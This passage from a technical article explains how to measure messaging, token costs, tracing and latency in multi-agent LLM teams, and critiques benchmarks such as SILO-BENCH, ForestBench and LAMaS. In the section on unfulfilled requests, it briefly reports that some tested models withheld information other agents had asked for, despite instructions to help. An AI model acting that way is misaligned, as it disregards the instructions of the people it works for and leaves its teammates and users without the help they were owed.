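Whether coordination levelled off therefore depends on how broadcasts are counted. A broadcast counts as one message in the published totals. The last row below instead counts one message for each recipient, assuming that every broadcast reaches all the other agents.

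| Average per run | 8 agents | 16 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to one named agent | 34.6 | 12.2 |
| Broadcasts | 12.3 | 34.0 |
| Copies delivered | 34.6 + (12.3 × 7) = 121 | 12.2 + (34.0 × 15) = 522 |

On this count, doubling the team more than quadruples the traffic, slightly faster than quadratic growth. Destefanis and Aste conclude that in the largest teams, adding agents no longer increases messaging overhead. That may be true of writing messages, but the amount to read probably keeps growing. How much the agents read is uncertain, because they had to collect their messages with a tool and may not have collected them all.

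### When files are cheaper than messages

Requiring teams to coordinate through files cut output tokens on the distributed task by about 25% for teams of four and 42% for teams of eight, compared with teams that were free to choose how to coordinate. On the chained task, the requirement raised output tokens by about 17% and 10%, respectively. With sixteen agents on the longest chain, it raised the tokens used per run from 333,000 to 578,000, and every run succeeded with or without it.

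Destefanis and Aste attribute the difference to how the teams worked without a rule requiring files. On the distributed task, agents told each other the same things in one-to-one messages, and a file removes that repetition. On the chained task, they were already passing work along in files, so the rule only gave them more files to write and read. They advise requiring files only if a team relies heavily on messages. Following this advice means first observing the team on the actual task, with a log that includes file operations.

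Message text accounts for only around 7% of the saving in output tokens. At list prices, the output cost of an eight-agent team on the distributed task fell from about $4.30 to $2.50 per run, or from roughly 290,000 tokens to 170,000 at $15 per million. Direct messages fell from about 10,500 tokens to 1,700. The rest of the saving presumably came from the reasoning and tool calls that surround each message, such as working out whom to ask and checking for a reply. A study that measured only the length of messages would have missed most of the saving.

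Output is also a small part of what a team processes, because each agent rereads its accumulated context on every turn, usually from a cache at a reduced price. For teams of eight on the distributed task, cached reads came to about 10.5 million tokens per run when files were optional and 6.6 million when they were mandatory. A log should record cached tokens separately, because they make up most of what the agents read and would dwarf the output in a combined total.

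### A coordinator in name only

Naming one agent the coordinator did not make it a hub. Destefanis and Aste looked for channels that carried significantly more than an even share of an agent's messages. In teams of eight, they found none among 1,170 channels on the distributed task and two among 1,077 on the chained task.

The test they used, a disparity filter at the 5% level, detects some kinds of hub but can miss others. In its standard form, it flags a channel from an agent with seven partners only if the agent sends at least about 39% of its messages through that channel. The filter would detect a coordinator that received most of every agent's messages while the other agents still talked among themselves. But if the others talked only to the coordinator, and it divided its messages evenly among them, the filter would flag no channels, even though every message went to or from the coordinator.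 That pattern is unlikely on the distributed task, where most agents had several lasting partners, but the filter should not be the only test for a hub.

The label didn't reliably improve results either. Destefanis and Aste had predicted that a coordinator would help settle the matter when two agents held contradictory versions of a rule. In teams of four with files allowed, 8 of 10 coordinator runs succeeded on the distributed version of this problem, against 12 of 20 flat runs, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42).

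These results concern a sentence that appeared only in the coordinator's prompt, and any agent could still message any other. In the centralised teams that Kim and colleagues tested, the software routed communication through the orchestrator, so the two studies don't conflict.

### What OpenTelemetry records

Most developers will not want to build their own recording tool. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for recording what software does, has been extending its conventions to AI agents. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and usually a link to the operation that contained it. These links connect the spans into a tree, called a trace.

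OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define one span for creating an agent and another, `invoke_agent`, for running it. An `invoke_agent` span can include the agent's name and identifier, the conversation it belongs to, the model, and the number of input, output and cached tokens. The span includes the text of prompts and replies only if the developer opts in. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.41 added a span for a whole workflow and separated calls to remote agents from calls to local ones.

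The conventions are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), written for the software company TrueFoundry, reports that they moved to their own repository in June 2026, and that by 21 August they had no official release there and still had "Development" status. Recording which version each trace used therefore helps when comparing counts from different months.

Wang lists five operations for agents: creating an agent, invoking an agent, invoking a workflow, planning, and executing a tool. The list doesn't include sending a message to another agent, so much of the information needed to count messages is missing or only implied.

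| Needed for a message count | Available in the standard agent spans |
|---|---|
| Sender | Implied, at best, by the span that contains the call |
| Receiver | Name or identifier of the invoked agent |
| Time | Start and end of the invocation |
| Size | Can be worked out only if the developer records the text |
| Token cost | Totals for the operation, with no figure for each message |
| Broadcasts and resends | No dedicated field |

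This may be enough for a centralised team in which the orchestrator calls workers one by one. Each invocation counts as an assignment and each return as a report, so the diorite team from the first section would have three `invoke_agent` spans and six messages. Communication is harder to reconstruct in a peer-based team whose agents keep running and exchange messages through a tool, because the messages appear as tool calls, mixed in with searches and calculations. Communication through a shared file is harder still to reconstruct, because the standard agent spans have no field that connects the agent that wrote the file with the agents that read it.

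Even the sender can be ambiguous. In April 2026, project contributor Krishnachaitanyakc pointed out in *Add gen_ai.agent.invocation.trigger attribute to invoke_agent spans* that when one agent's span sits inside another's, the trace shows only that the inner agent ran while the outer one was active. The outer agent may have delegated the work, or something else may have started the inner agent then. The proposal adds a field that marks each invocation as direct or triggered by another agent. This would separate delegation from other calls, but it still wouldn't identify individual messages.

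Recording the text can lead to a different counting error. The optional field for input messages contains the chat history sent to the model, and agents typically resend that history with every call. A script that adds up the messages in this field will count an early instruction again on each later call. It will also count user requests and tool results, which did not come from another agent.

Anyone who runs each agent as a separate process, as Destefanis and Aste did, also has to connect the records from those processes. OpenTelemetry warns in *Help us stabilize environment variable context propagation* (2026) that, without a shared way to pass trace information between processes, the spans from each one can end up in separate traces. A run with eight agents might then look like eight unrelated runs with no messages between them. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, tells its customers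 to put the same conversation identifier on all the spans of an agent session, which at least lets an analyst collect them.

More tools now produce these traces without extra work. Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic began a public beta that exports traces from its agent platform in OpenTelemetry's format. For a framework without such support, someone has to find the right places in the code, match its operations to the conventions and test the result. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) calls this substantial engineering work and reports trials in which a team of agents did much of it while engineers reviewed the plan and the code.

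The developer still has to add the missing fields. PlexusOne's *OpenTelemetry Semantic Conventions for Agentic AI*, an independent extension, adds a group of fields for handovers between agents. A smaller solution is to record the sender, the receivers, a message identifier and a pointer to any earlier attempt in the messaging tool's span, and the path and version in the file tools' spans. Wang recommends keeping the standard fields alongside any custom ones, so that ordinary monitoring software can still read the trace.

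## Checking whether the messages were useful

A log can show how many messages the agents exchanged, but not whether any of them helped. In the invented run in the previous section, B's question about the date format took 40 tokens and may have prevented a bug, while C's second reading of an unchanged file took 500 and probably achieved nothing.

Message totals from real runs aren't much more informative. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared successful and failed runs by teams that had to pool information. Agents sent an average of 31.2 messages each in the successful runs and 27.4 in the failed ones. The successful teams also finished sooner, in 8.3 rounds instead of 12.7. Capping the number of messages to reduce waste might have cut into the exchanges that made those teams succeed.

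### Messages per pair of agents

No agent can solve a SILO-BENCH task alone, because Liu and colleagues divide the input among the team. Ten agents might each hold a tenth of a list, for example, and all have to submit the largest number in the whole list. The benchmark has 30 tasks, ten at each of three levels:

- Level I: one agent can collect a partial result from each of the others (finding the largest number)
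- Level II: agents mainly need data from their neighbours (running totals)
- Level III: any agent may need data from any other (sorting the whole list)

The teams had 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 agents, which communicated through direct messages, broadcasts or shared files. Every agent in a team ran on the same open model, either DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B or Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. This gave 54 configurations with 30 tasks each, or 1,620 experiments. Success rates averaged 36.9% for DeepSeek, 16.9% for GPT-OSS and 8.2% for Qwen, though stronger models have come out since.

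To compare teams of different sizes, Liu and colleagues divide the number of messages by the number of possible sender-receiver pairs:

density = messages / N(N − 1)

Here *N* is the number of agents. If ten agents send 45 messages, the density is 45 / (10 × 9) = 0.5, or one message for every two pairs. In teams that use shared files, successfully reading another agent's file counts as a message.

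Density falls steeply as teams grow, and Liu and colleagues conclude that agents interact less just when they need to interact more. But the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of team size, so density can fall while each agent sends more. Multiplying the density by N − 1 gives the number of messages per agent. These are the figures for DeepSeek:

| Agents | Density | Messages sent per agent |
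|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.80 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 1.19 | 10.7 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 13.7 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 12.3 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 13.9 |

Between the smallest and largest teams, density fell to a twentieth and messages per agent rose fivefold.

Whether a density is too low depends on the task. To find the largest number in a list, the agents can each send their largest number to one agent, which sends the answer back to the others. That takes 2(N − 1) messages, a density of 2/N, so 100 agents need a density of only 0.02. This minimum averages 0.29 over the six team sizes. DeepSeek teams using direct messages averaged 0.76 on Level I tasks, about two and a half times the minimum.

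Some of the messages above the minimum may have been useful. In one successful run, each of ten agents checked its understanding with two neighbours before submitting, and Liu and colleagues credit these checks with preventing disagreements. Comparing the messages sent with those the task requires can still show which ones may have been unnecessary. On a running-total task with 20 agents, most messages went to neighbours, as they should, but agents also wrote to others who had no use for the data. Density alone would not have shown this because it doesn't measure who received the messages.

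### How much success the team lost

Liu and colleagues also gave all the data for each task to a single agent. They then calculated a "relative coordination cost":

relative coordination cost = 1 − (team success rate / single-agent success rate)

On Level III tasks sized for two agents, GPT-OSS succeeded 80.0% of the time alone and 41.0% as a team, a relative drop of 48.8% (1 − 41.0/80.0). On tasks sized for ten agents, it succeeded 60.0% of the time alone and 9.0% as a team, a relative drop of 85%.

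The single agent did worse on the larger tasks because the amount of data grows with the team, which makes the ratio hard to interpret for the largest teams. On Level I tasks sized for 100 agents, success fell from 20.0% with a single agent to 10.0% with the team, a relative drop of 50%. That is slightly more than the 48.8% above, although the team lost only 10 percentage points instead of 39. It's best to publish both success rates beside the ratio.

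This measure compares success rates and, despite its name, doesn't count tokens or time. A team that used ten times as many tokens as the single agent and succeeded equally often would have a cost of zero. The measure also can't show why a team failed. The agents may have sent the wrong information, sent it too late, or received everything they needed and combined it incorrectly.

### Did the agents have the information?

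Liu and colleagues mainly blame the last of these. They say agents often acquire enough information but can't combine it, which they call the "Communication-Reasoning Gap". If they are right, better messaging wouldn't help these teams much.

Part of Liu and colleagues' evidence is the difference between the success rate and a score that gives credit for partly correct answers. On Level I tasks, DeepSeek's success rate was 62.0% and its partial score was 88.0%. They infer from this 26-point gap that the agents together held nearly all the information they needed.

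The definitions don't support that inference. The Level I partial score is the share of agents whose answers fall within a tolerance of the correct answer, while the success rate depends on the share that are exactly right. The gap between them therefore shows that many agents came close, but not what information they had received. Suppose the task is to average numbers held by 100 agents. An agent that heard from only 90 of them could easily get close, and so could one that heard from everyone but made a small mistake. The partial scores on the harder levels have similar problems. A Level II agent can often work out some of its section from its own data, and an agent that sorts a list using poor information will still put some items in the right order.

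The published partial scores are also inconsistent. DeepSeek's partial scores average 58.5% across the three levels but 47.4% across the three communication methods, although both groupings cover the same experiments in equal parts. The overall gap could therefore be about 22 points or about 10. The success rates agree to within a point across the two groupings.

The logs are better evidence that the problem Liu and colleagues describe is real. They classified 301 runs, of which 148 failed. In 86 of the failures, the log shows that an agent had received all the data it needed and still got the answer wrong. For example, one agent submitted 619 when the answer was 620.

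However, in 112 of the 148 failures (76%), an agent submitted an answer before hearing from enough of the others. One agent answered after receiving data from only 28 of 100. Of the 86 runs with a calculation error, 45 also had an early submission. The other 41, or 28% of the failures, had no early submission.

Liu and colleagues also count failing to notice missing data as a reasoning failure. That's reasonable, but it needs a different fix. Software that rejected answers until every agent had reported would prevent many early submissions but wouldn't improve the agents' arithmetic.

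Some of the difficulty would also remain without a team. GPT-OSS working alone solved only 10.0% of the Level III tasks for 100 agents, even when given all the data. A more direct test would save everything an agent had received by the time it submitted, then give it to a fresh agent in one tidy prompt. If the fresh agent usually solved the task, the information was sufficient and something about working in the team hindered the original agent. If the fresh agent failed even with complete data, the task was probably too hard for the model.

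### The cost of reading a message

SILO-BENCH's token measure adds up the tokens that all the agents write and divides by the number of rounds. It leaves out the tokens they read. Qwen had the highest count by this measure, at 874 tokens per round, compared with 323 for DeepSeek. But each DeepSeek agent had accumulated an average of about 8,500 tokens of messages in its context, compared with about 2,300 for each Qwen agent.

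Leaving out the tokens agents spend reading messages also makes the overhead of broadcasts look small. GPT-OSS teams wrote 149 tokens per round with broadcasts and 580 with direct messages, but each broadcast went to the whole team.

An agent rereads its context on every turn, so each recipient reads a message again for as long as it stays there. If agent A sends a 400-token message to four others, and each of the five agents then takes ten more turns with the message in its context, the message adds 20,000 input tokens across those turns.

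| | Calculation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A writes the message | 400 | 400 |
| A rereads it | 10 × 400 | 4,000 |
| The other four read it | 4 × 10 × 400 | 16,000 |

Counting only output tokens would give 400 and miss the 20,000 tokens that the agents read. A lone agent that wrote the same text as a note to itself would also read 4,000 tokens when rereading it, so sharing adds only the tokens in the last row.

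The cost in money depends on caching. Assume that output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, and that the provider gives a 90% discount on text it has already processed for the same agent. Without the discount, reading the message costs ten times as much as writing it. With the discount, only each agent's first reading is charged at full price, and the total cost of reading is slightly less than twice the cost of writing. Long messages sent early are expensive because agents have more turns left in which to reread them.

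*AgentTaxo* calls token duplication a "communication tax" and identifies it as a major source of inefficiency in agent teams. It sorts agents into planners, reasoners and verifiers so that researchers can compare where duplication arises in systems that use different role names. To apply this to a trace, an analyst labels each model call with the agent's role, adds up the tokens, and checks how much of each agent's input repeats text other agents already produced.

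A model provider's bill doesn't give this breakdown. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts communication tokens in a separate category from input, reasoning and output tokens, but on a bill the same message appears as output for the sender and as input for each receiver. Separating out the communication tokens requires the message identifiers and recipients in the log.

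In *Tokenomics*, Salim and colleagues (2026) instead measured how many tokens each phase of work used. They ran ChatDev, a simulated software company in which agents play roles such as programmer and tester, on 30 small projects using GPT-5. They logged every model call and matched ChatDev's internal phases to familiar stages of software development.

| Phase | Average share of tokens when it occurred | Projects that included it | Share averaged over all 30 |
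|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | 59.4% | 30 | 59.4% |
| Documentation | 20.1% | 30 | 20.1% |
| Initial coding | 8.6% | 30 | 8.6% |
| Code completion | 26.8% | 6 | 5.4% |
| Testing | 10.3% | 12 | 4.1% |
| Design | 2.4% | 30 | 2.4% |

The second column adds up to more than 100% because ChatDev skipped code completion and testing in many projects. The last column corrects for this. Code completion accounted for only about a twentieth of the average project's tokens, though without the correction it appears to be the second-largest use of them.

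Salim and colleagues found that input made up 53.9% of all tokens, output 24.4% and reasoning 21.6%. The roughly two-to-one ratio of input to output is weaker evidence of a communication tax than they believe, because a reviewer has to read the code before commenting on it, and so would a single agent checking its own work. They had no single-agent baseline and didn't measure how much of the input was duplicated. The ratio also varies widely between systems. In the eight-agent coding teams that Destefanis and Aste recorded, cached input alone was about 36 times output.

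The study didn't measure how many bugs the code reviews removed, so their 59.4% share of the tokens doesn't show that they were wasteful. To find out whether review was worth the tokens, a researcher would have to grade programs produced with and without it.

### New information and repetition

Another way to judge messages is to compare their contents. GEMMAS, a set of measures that Lee, Chang and colleagues published in 2025, represents a run as a graph of agents and the information that passes between them. Its information diversity score measures how much the messages differ in meaning, and its unnecessary path ratio measures the share of reasoning paths through the graph that are redundant.

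Suppose a planner sends a question to two researchers, and both send the same finding to a writer. Diversity is low, so one of the two paths looks unnecessary, but whether to remove it depends on why the team has two researchers. If they were supposed to cover different topics, one of them duplicated the other's work, but if they were supposed to provide independent confirmation, their agreement is useful.

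Software can measure differences in meaning fairly well. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, to score the diversity of ideas from agent teams. When five experts compared pairs of outputs, the scores from the paper's three measures matched their judgment of which was more diverse in 81% to 87% of cases. This supports using such scores for brainstorming, where variety is part of the goal, but it doesn't show that more diverse messages are more useful for fixing a bug.

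The logical relation between two messages also doesn't show whether they were useful. *MASCOT* (2026), a study of companion agents, classified pairs of turns by whether one followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. A turn that follows from an earlier one may confirm it or be redundant. A contradiction may be a useful challenge or a sign of confusion, and a turn with neither relation may add something new or be off topic.

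A redundancy score also needs a baseline. Kim and colleagues measured output similarity of 0.50 in decentralised teams, 0.46 in hybrid teams, 0.41 in centralised teams and 0.48 in independent teams, whose agents exchanged no messages. Much of the similarity therefore probably came from giving the same job to copies of the same model. Kim and colleagues also report that high redundancy went with lower success, but the correlation was only −0.136, which accounts for about 2% of the variation.

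They also tried to measure what the agents learned, by estimating how uncertain the agents were about key quantities before and after coordinating. On the financial research task, uncertainty fell by an average of 1.4 bits in successful trials and 0.4 bits in failed ones. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Larger reductions in uncertainty also went with larger gains over a single agent (r = 0.71). On the Minecraft crafting task, the correlation was only 0.18 and could have been due to chance, which makes sense if the agents had little to tell one another.

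This measure reflects usefulness better than a count of repeated words does, but it covers a whole round of coordination, so it can't show which messages mattered. An agent can also become more certain because another agent has persuaded it of something false.

### Following information from one agent to the next

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ForestBench*, convert traces from different systems into a common kind of graph. Each message, tool call or decision is a node, and an arrow connects two nodes if information passed from one to the other. They then calculate several measures, including these three:

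- node validity: the share of actions, apart from final outputs, with at least one arrow leading to a later action
- mean uptake: the share of arrows that connect texts whose embeddings are similar enough to pass a fixed threshold
- content redundancy: the share of nodes that duplicate another node's text after minor differences in formatting have been removed

For example, a planner might brief two researchers, and a writer might use only the first researcher's report. The planner and both researchers count towards node validity, which is 2/3 if the second report never reaches the writer. But if the software automatically puts both reports in the writer's prompt, the graph may have an arrow from each researcher to the writer, which raises node validity to 1 even if the writer ignores the second report.

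That may explain why node validity hardly varied. Chen and colleagues tested six frameworks (software packages or methods for organising agent teams) on 844 questions and tasks. Five scored 1.000 and the other, Swarm, scored 0.968. The other measures varied more.

| Framework | Accuracy | Mean uptake | Content redundancy | Forest Match | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.569 | 0.249 | 0.000 | 0.316 | 3,227 |
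| AutoGen | 0.551 | 0.210 | 0.011 | 0.406 | 1,783 |
| MAS-GPT | 0.546 | 0.267 | 0.009 | 0.421 | 2,457 |
| AFlow | 0.538 | 0.309 | 0.167 | 0.347 | 2,432 |
| MetaGPT | 0.533 | 0.324 | 0.022 | 0.395 | 2,329 |
| Swarm | 0.531 | 0.253 | 0.051 | 0.350 | 1,936 |

The two most accurate frameworks had the lowest uptake. This is a reason to be cautious about treating a higher score as better, though six frameworks with such similar accuracies are not enough to show that uptake is harmful. Uptake depends on how closely a response resembles the message it follows, so an agent that repeats a message may score higher than one that acts on it. For example, if a tester reports that a program crashes on empty files and the programmer replies with ten lines of corrected code, the reply may look quite different from the report.

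The redundancy measure has the opposite weakness, because it detects only near-exact copies. Debate scored 0.000, although agents in a debate can easily restate their positions in new words. The measure is good at detecting software that sends the same text repeatedly, which probably explains AFlow's score of 0.167, since AFlow runs several solvers in parallel.

Forest Match compares the shape of a run with the shapes of ten successful runs on the same task. The comparison covers the agents' roles, the connections between roles and the size of the graph. Chen and colleagues generated the successful runs with the same six frameworks, after giving them the correct answers as targets. They excluded a framework's own runs when scoring that framework. They present Forest Match as a measure of resemblance, and it would be a mistake to use it as a measure of quality, since Debate had the lowest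 Forest Match score and the highest accuracy.

Forest Match also falls only slightly when a graph is damaged. When Chen and colleagues deleted nodes from the graphs, the largest drop was 0.058, at a deletion setting of 0.5. The best and worst frameworks differ by 0.105, so a graph that had lost about half its actions could still outscore an intact graph from another framework.

These measures are fast enough to run on every trace. Scoring 1,000 traces took 0.7 seconds, compared with roughly 34 minutes for a language-model judge. They can help find runs that someone should read, such as one with an unusually high redundancy score.

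### Requests that nobody fulfils

A request is easier to judge than most messages because it states what should happen next. In Sun, Zhang and colleagues' *Collab-Overcooked*, two agents prepare meals in a simulated kitchen and often have access to different equipment. In one run, Bob needs a bell pepper but can't use the ingredient dispenser, so he asks Alice to take one out and put it on the counter. The benchmark evaluates Bob's request and Alice's response separately. If the pepper never arrives, a reader can use the trace to check whether Bob asked for the wrong thing or Alice failed to help.

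*Beyond Task Success*, an audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies this idea to whole runs in an extended version of the same kitchen. It traces what happened after each communication, using models from three families in different pairings. Teams with high task success often still fulfilled requests late or not at all, and took redundant actions. Prompts that encouraged agents to reason about their partner's beliefs improved some of the measures but didn't reliably solve these problems.

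The audit also added kitchens in which either agent could finish the meal alone. There, a request is worth making only if it saves more effort than it takes, whereas even a badly handled request may be better than none when the agents have to cooperate.

Requests can go unfulfilled even when the message arrives and helping is easy. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested eight models in a setting where helping had almost no downside for the helper and the instructions told agents to help. Some models still withheld information that others had asked for. A log that records only delivery would show those requests as successful messages.

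To run a similar audit, an analyst can list every request and record whether it was necessary, whether the right agent received it, whether that agent fulfilled it, and whether the requester used the result. The last check identifies help that arrived after the requester had given up or done the job itself. In the invented run from the previous section, C answered B's question about the date format after 13 seconds, so the request counts as fulfilled. To find out whether B used the answer, the analyst would have to check the date format in B's code.

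Agents sometimes make requests in ordinary sentences, such as "I still don't have the sales figures". An audit that counts only formal requests will miss these, so two people should label a sample of messages independently before anyone relies on the totals.

### Does success rise with message density?

Kim and colleagues fitted a curve that seems to answer this:

S = 0.73 + 0.28 ln(c)

*S* is the success rate, ln is the natural logarithm, and *c* is the number of messages per turn. This density differs from the one in SILO-BENCH, which divides by the number of pairs of agents. Single agents and independent teams are excluded because they send no messages, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

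Only three architectures remain, and each has one value of *c* across all models and tasks. The last column below is messages per turn multiplied by the average number of turns.

| Architecture | Messages per turn | Success predicted by the curve | Actual success | Approximate messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.24 | 0.330 | 0.452 | 10.6 |
| Centralised | 0.39 | 0.466 | 0.463 | 10.8 |
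| Decentralised | 0.41 | 0.480 | 0.477 | 10.7 |

The curve fits centralised and decentralised teams almost perfectly but misses hybrid teams by 12 percentage points. A logarithmic curve through the centralised and decentralised averages alone has the published coefficients, after rounding. A least-squares fit to all three averages is much flatter, roughly S = 0.50 + 0.04 ln(c).

Kim and colleagues report an R-squared of 0.68 and a p-value below 0.001. With only three data points, that R-squared would give a p-value of about 0.38, so they presumably counted many configurations separately. That wouldn't help much, because all the configurations within an architecture share one density. Testing more configurations would improve the estimate of each architecture's success rate, but there would still be only three densities to compare.

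They also say that success levels off at about 0.39 messages per turn, and cite hybrid teams as an example of what happens beyond that point. But hybrid teams have the lowest message density of the three. A logarithmic curve also never levels off, and theirs predicts a 73% success rate at one message per turn.

The last column of the table suggests a simpler explanation, since all three kinds of team sent nearly the same number of messages per task. Hybrid teams had a lower message density because they took more turns. Single agents, which sent no messages, had a success rate of 0.466, about the same as the teams that communicated. In Kim and colleagues' regression, message density had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.585).

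Testing whether density matters would require keeping the architecture, model and tasks the same and changing only how many messages the agents may send.

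## Measuring delay and finding the bottleneck

Adding up each agent's messages and tokens gives the team's total, but adding up their working times can overstate the delay, because agents can work simultaneously. Suppose an orchestrator plans for 4 seconds, three workers then run in parallel for 10, 12 and 30 seconds, and the orchestrator takes 6 seconds to summarise their reports. The agents do 62 seconds of work (4 + 10 + 12 + 30 + 6), but the user waits only 40 seconds (4 + 30 + 6).

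Those 40 seconds are the length of the critical path, the slowest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems*, contrast it with total cost:

T = the largest value, over all paths, of the sum of t(o) for the steps on that path

C = the sum of c(o) for all steps

Here t(o) is the time step o takes and c(o) is its cost. Every step adds to C, but only the steps on the slowest path determine T.

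Cutting the 10-second worker to 1 second would save no time, though it would probably save tokens. Cutting the 30-second worker to 12 seconds would shorten the run to 22 seconds. Cutting it further would save no more time, because the summary would still have to wait for the worker that already takes 12 seconds. The critical path can change after any improvement, so it's worth recalculating each time.

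The speed-up is 62 / 40 = 1.55. This compares the run with the same steps done one after another, not with a single agent, which would have no assignments to plan or reports to combine. If a single agent finished the task in 35 seconds, the team would be slower despite its speed-up.

### Splitting up the elapsed time

To find out what filled the 40 seconds, an analyst needs more than the times of the messages. The log should also include when each agent sent a request to the model, when the first and last tokens came back, and when each tool call started and ended. The clocks on different machines also have to agree, or a report may appear to arrive before its author sent it. The analyst can then do the following:

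1. Draw a timeline for each agent and label every moment as model inference, a tool call, queueing, or waiting for another agent.
2. Start at the final answer and find the last input that the agent needed before it could begin that step. Go to the step that produced this input, and repeat until reaching the user's request.
3. Add up the labels along the resulting path.

With some invented details for the example, the result might look like this:

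| Seconds on the critical path | Model inference | Tool calls | Queueing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Slowest worker | 13 | 12 | 5 | 30 |
| Summary | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Whole path | 22 | 12 | 6 | 40 |

Waiting for another agent has no column because the path switches to the agent that is doing the work. The orchestrator's own timeline shows 30 seconds of waiting, but not that a tool caused 12 of them. Waiting does belong on the path if a finished report sits unread. This can easily happen when agents have to check for messages with a tool, as they did in the coding teams that Destefanis and Aste studied.

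Queueing is hard to separate from inference because the delay before the first token includes both the wait for a place on the model server and the time the server takes to process the prompt. Anyone who runs their own server can log the two separately. With a hosted model, a rough alternative is to send a prompt of the same length at a quiet time and treat any extra delay in the real run as queueing.

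### Four measures of a bottleneck

An agent's share of the critical path is the most direct measure. In the example, the slowest worker has 75%, the orchestrator has 25%, and the other two workers have none.

Measuring worker idle time can help identify ways to shorten a run. The two faster workers finish 20 and 18 seconds before the slowest. If the orchestrator could divide the 52 seconds of work evenly among all three, the run would take about 27 seconds instead of 40. The idle time itself usually costs nothing, since providers charge for tokens.

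Queue length is the number of reports and requests waiting to be processed by the orchestrator. It is evidence of an overloaded orchestrator only if the queue grows while the orchestrator is busy with something else. In the example, two reports wait only because the orchestrator needs the third before it can start, so they are not evidence of overload.

Slow-tail latency is usually measured as the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of calls finish. It should be reported with the median because one worker's slow call can delay a team that waits for all its workers. If each worker independently has a 5% chance of being unusually slow, the chance that at least one of *n* workers is slow is 1 − 0.95^n, or about 14% for three workers and 40% for ten.

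A mean far above the median can come from differences between types of task rather than occasional slow calls. *KARL* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions by searching for information, reports latency for 2,700 runs of GPT-5.2 across six sets of tasks. The average latencies of the six sets had a mean of 82.7 seconds and a median of 25.2, and most of the variation came from the type of task. Percentiles are more informative when calculated separately for each type.

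### Model time and tool time

*DynAMO* (Kushwaha, Vardhan and colleagues, 2026) timed a system that handles industrial maintenance requests, such as investigating a vibrating chiller. A language model plans the work as a graph of tasks. Agents then retrieve sensor data, look for anomalies, match them to known faults and write work orders. The tests used 141 requests and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

Kushwaha and colleagues did not time the tools in their first breakdown, so it counted tool time as zero and put the model's share above 95%. After reviewers objected, they repeated the test with a simulated delay of 0.8 to 2.5 seconds for each tool call. Model inference and orchestration then took 90.97% of the time and tools took 9.03%.

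The 9% share for tools partly reflects the delays the researchers chose. If every tool call took ten times as long, tools would account for about half the total (90.3 / (90.3 + 90.97)). The 91% also combines inference with orchestration and any queueing at the model server, so it doesn't show whether a faster model or a larger server would help more. *KARL* found a similar balance, with an average time to the first actionable token of 52.0 seconds, of which the model took 49.0 and tools took 3.1.

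Kushwaha and colleagues also report that running independent tasks in parallel cut the median time from 308.5 to 190.5 seconds, a speed-up of 1.62. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that only about 40% of the plans had any tasks that could run in parallel, since the other 60% should have gained nothing. When they ran one workflow five times in parallel and five times sequentially, the speed-up was only 1.01. The sequential runs took between 452 and 1,099 seconds, so random variation may account for some of the 1.62 speed-up.

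### Training a team to finish sooner

Shi and colleagues' system, LAMaS, uses the critical path to train an orchestrator. For each question, the orchestrator chooses which operators to run from a library, and in what order. The operators include solving a problem step by step, choosing the most consistent of several answers, and running code to find errors. Training rewards correct answers, penalises cost and time, and adjusts the balance to keep average accuracy above a floor.

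Each operator's time penalty depends on its weight:

w(o) = ℓ(o) / T

Here ℓ(o) is the length of the longest path through the operator. In the example, the slowest worker has a weight of 1 and the 10-second worker (4 + 10 + 6) / 40 = 0.5, so even a worker with 20 seconds to spare receives half the penalty. A second component monitors the answers as they arrive and can skip operators that haven't started, for instance when the early answers agree.

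Shi and colleagues compared LAMaS with three other systems that learn how to arrange agents, all using GPT-4o mini. The benchmarks cover school mathematics (GSM8K), short programs (HumanEval), competition mathematics (MATH) and professional knowledge (MMLU-Pro).

| Seconds per question | One direct answer | MaAS | Fastest of the three other systems | LAMaS without the time penalty | LAMaS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
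| GSM8K | 5.4 | 48.1 | 32.3 | 15.8 | 11.7 |
| HumanEval | 10.2 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 35.6 | 21.0 |
| MATH | 10.2 | 109.9 | 60.7 | 35.3 | 28.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 2.7 | 49.1 | 46.7 | 22.5 | 14.8 |

The headline reduction of 55.6% to 75.6% is relative to MaAS, the most accurate of the three other systems. The reduction is 53% to 68% relative to the fastest of the three on each benchmark.

Even without the time penalty, LAMaS achieved 44% to 92% of its total latency reduction over MaAS. Adding the penalty cut latency by a further 19% to 41%, with almost no change in accuracy. The critical-path weighting itself made a modest difference, since the full system was only 8% to 10% faster than a version that penalised all operators equally.

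The experiment also supports counting output tokens along the critical path as a simple substitute for timing. Shi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 between this count and elapsed time, but the correlation between their published averages is about 0.99. In every team, each token on the path corresponds to 16 to 21 milliseconds. The count would be a worse substitute with slow tools or a crowded server, because those delays produce no tokens.

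In a later version in *TAMAS*, Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026) present LAMaS as a platform that returns each answer with the timing of every operator, the critical path and the cost, so developers don't have to reconstruct the path from logs.

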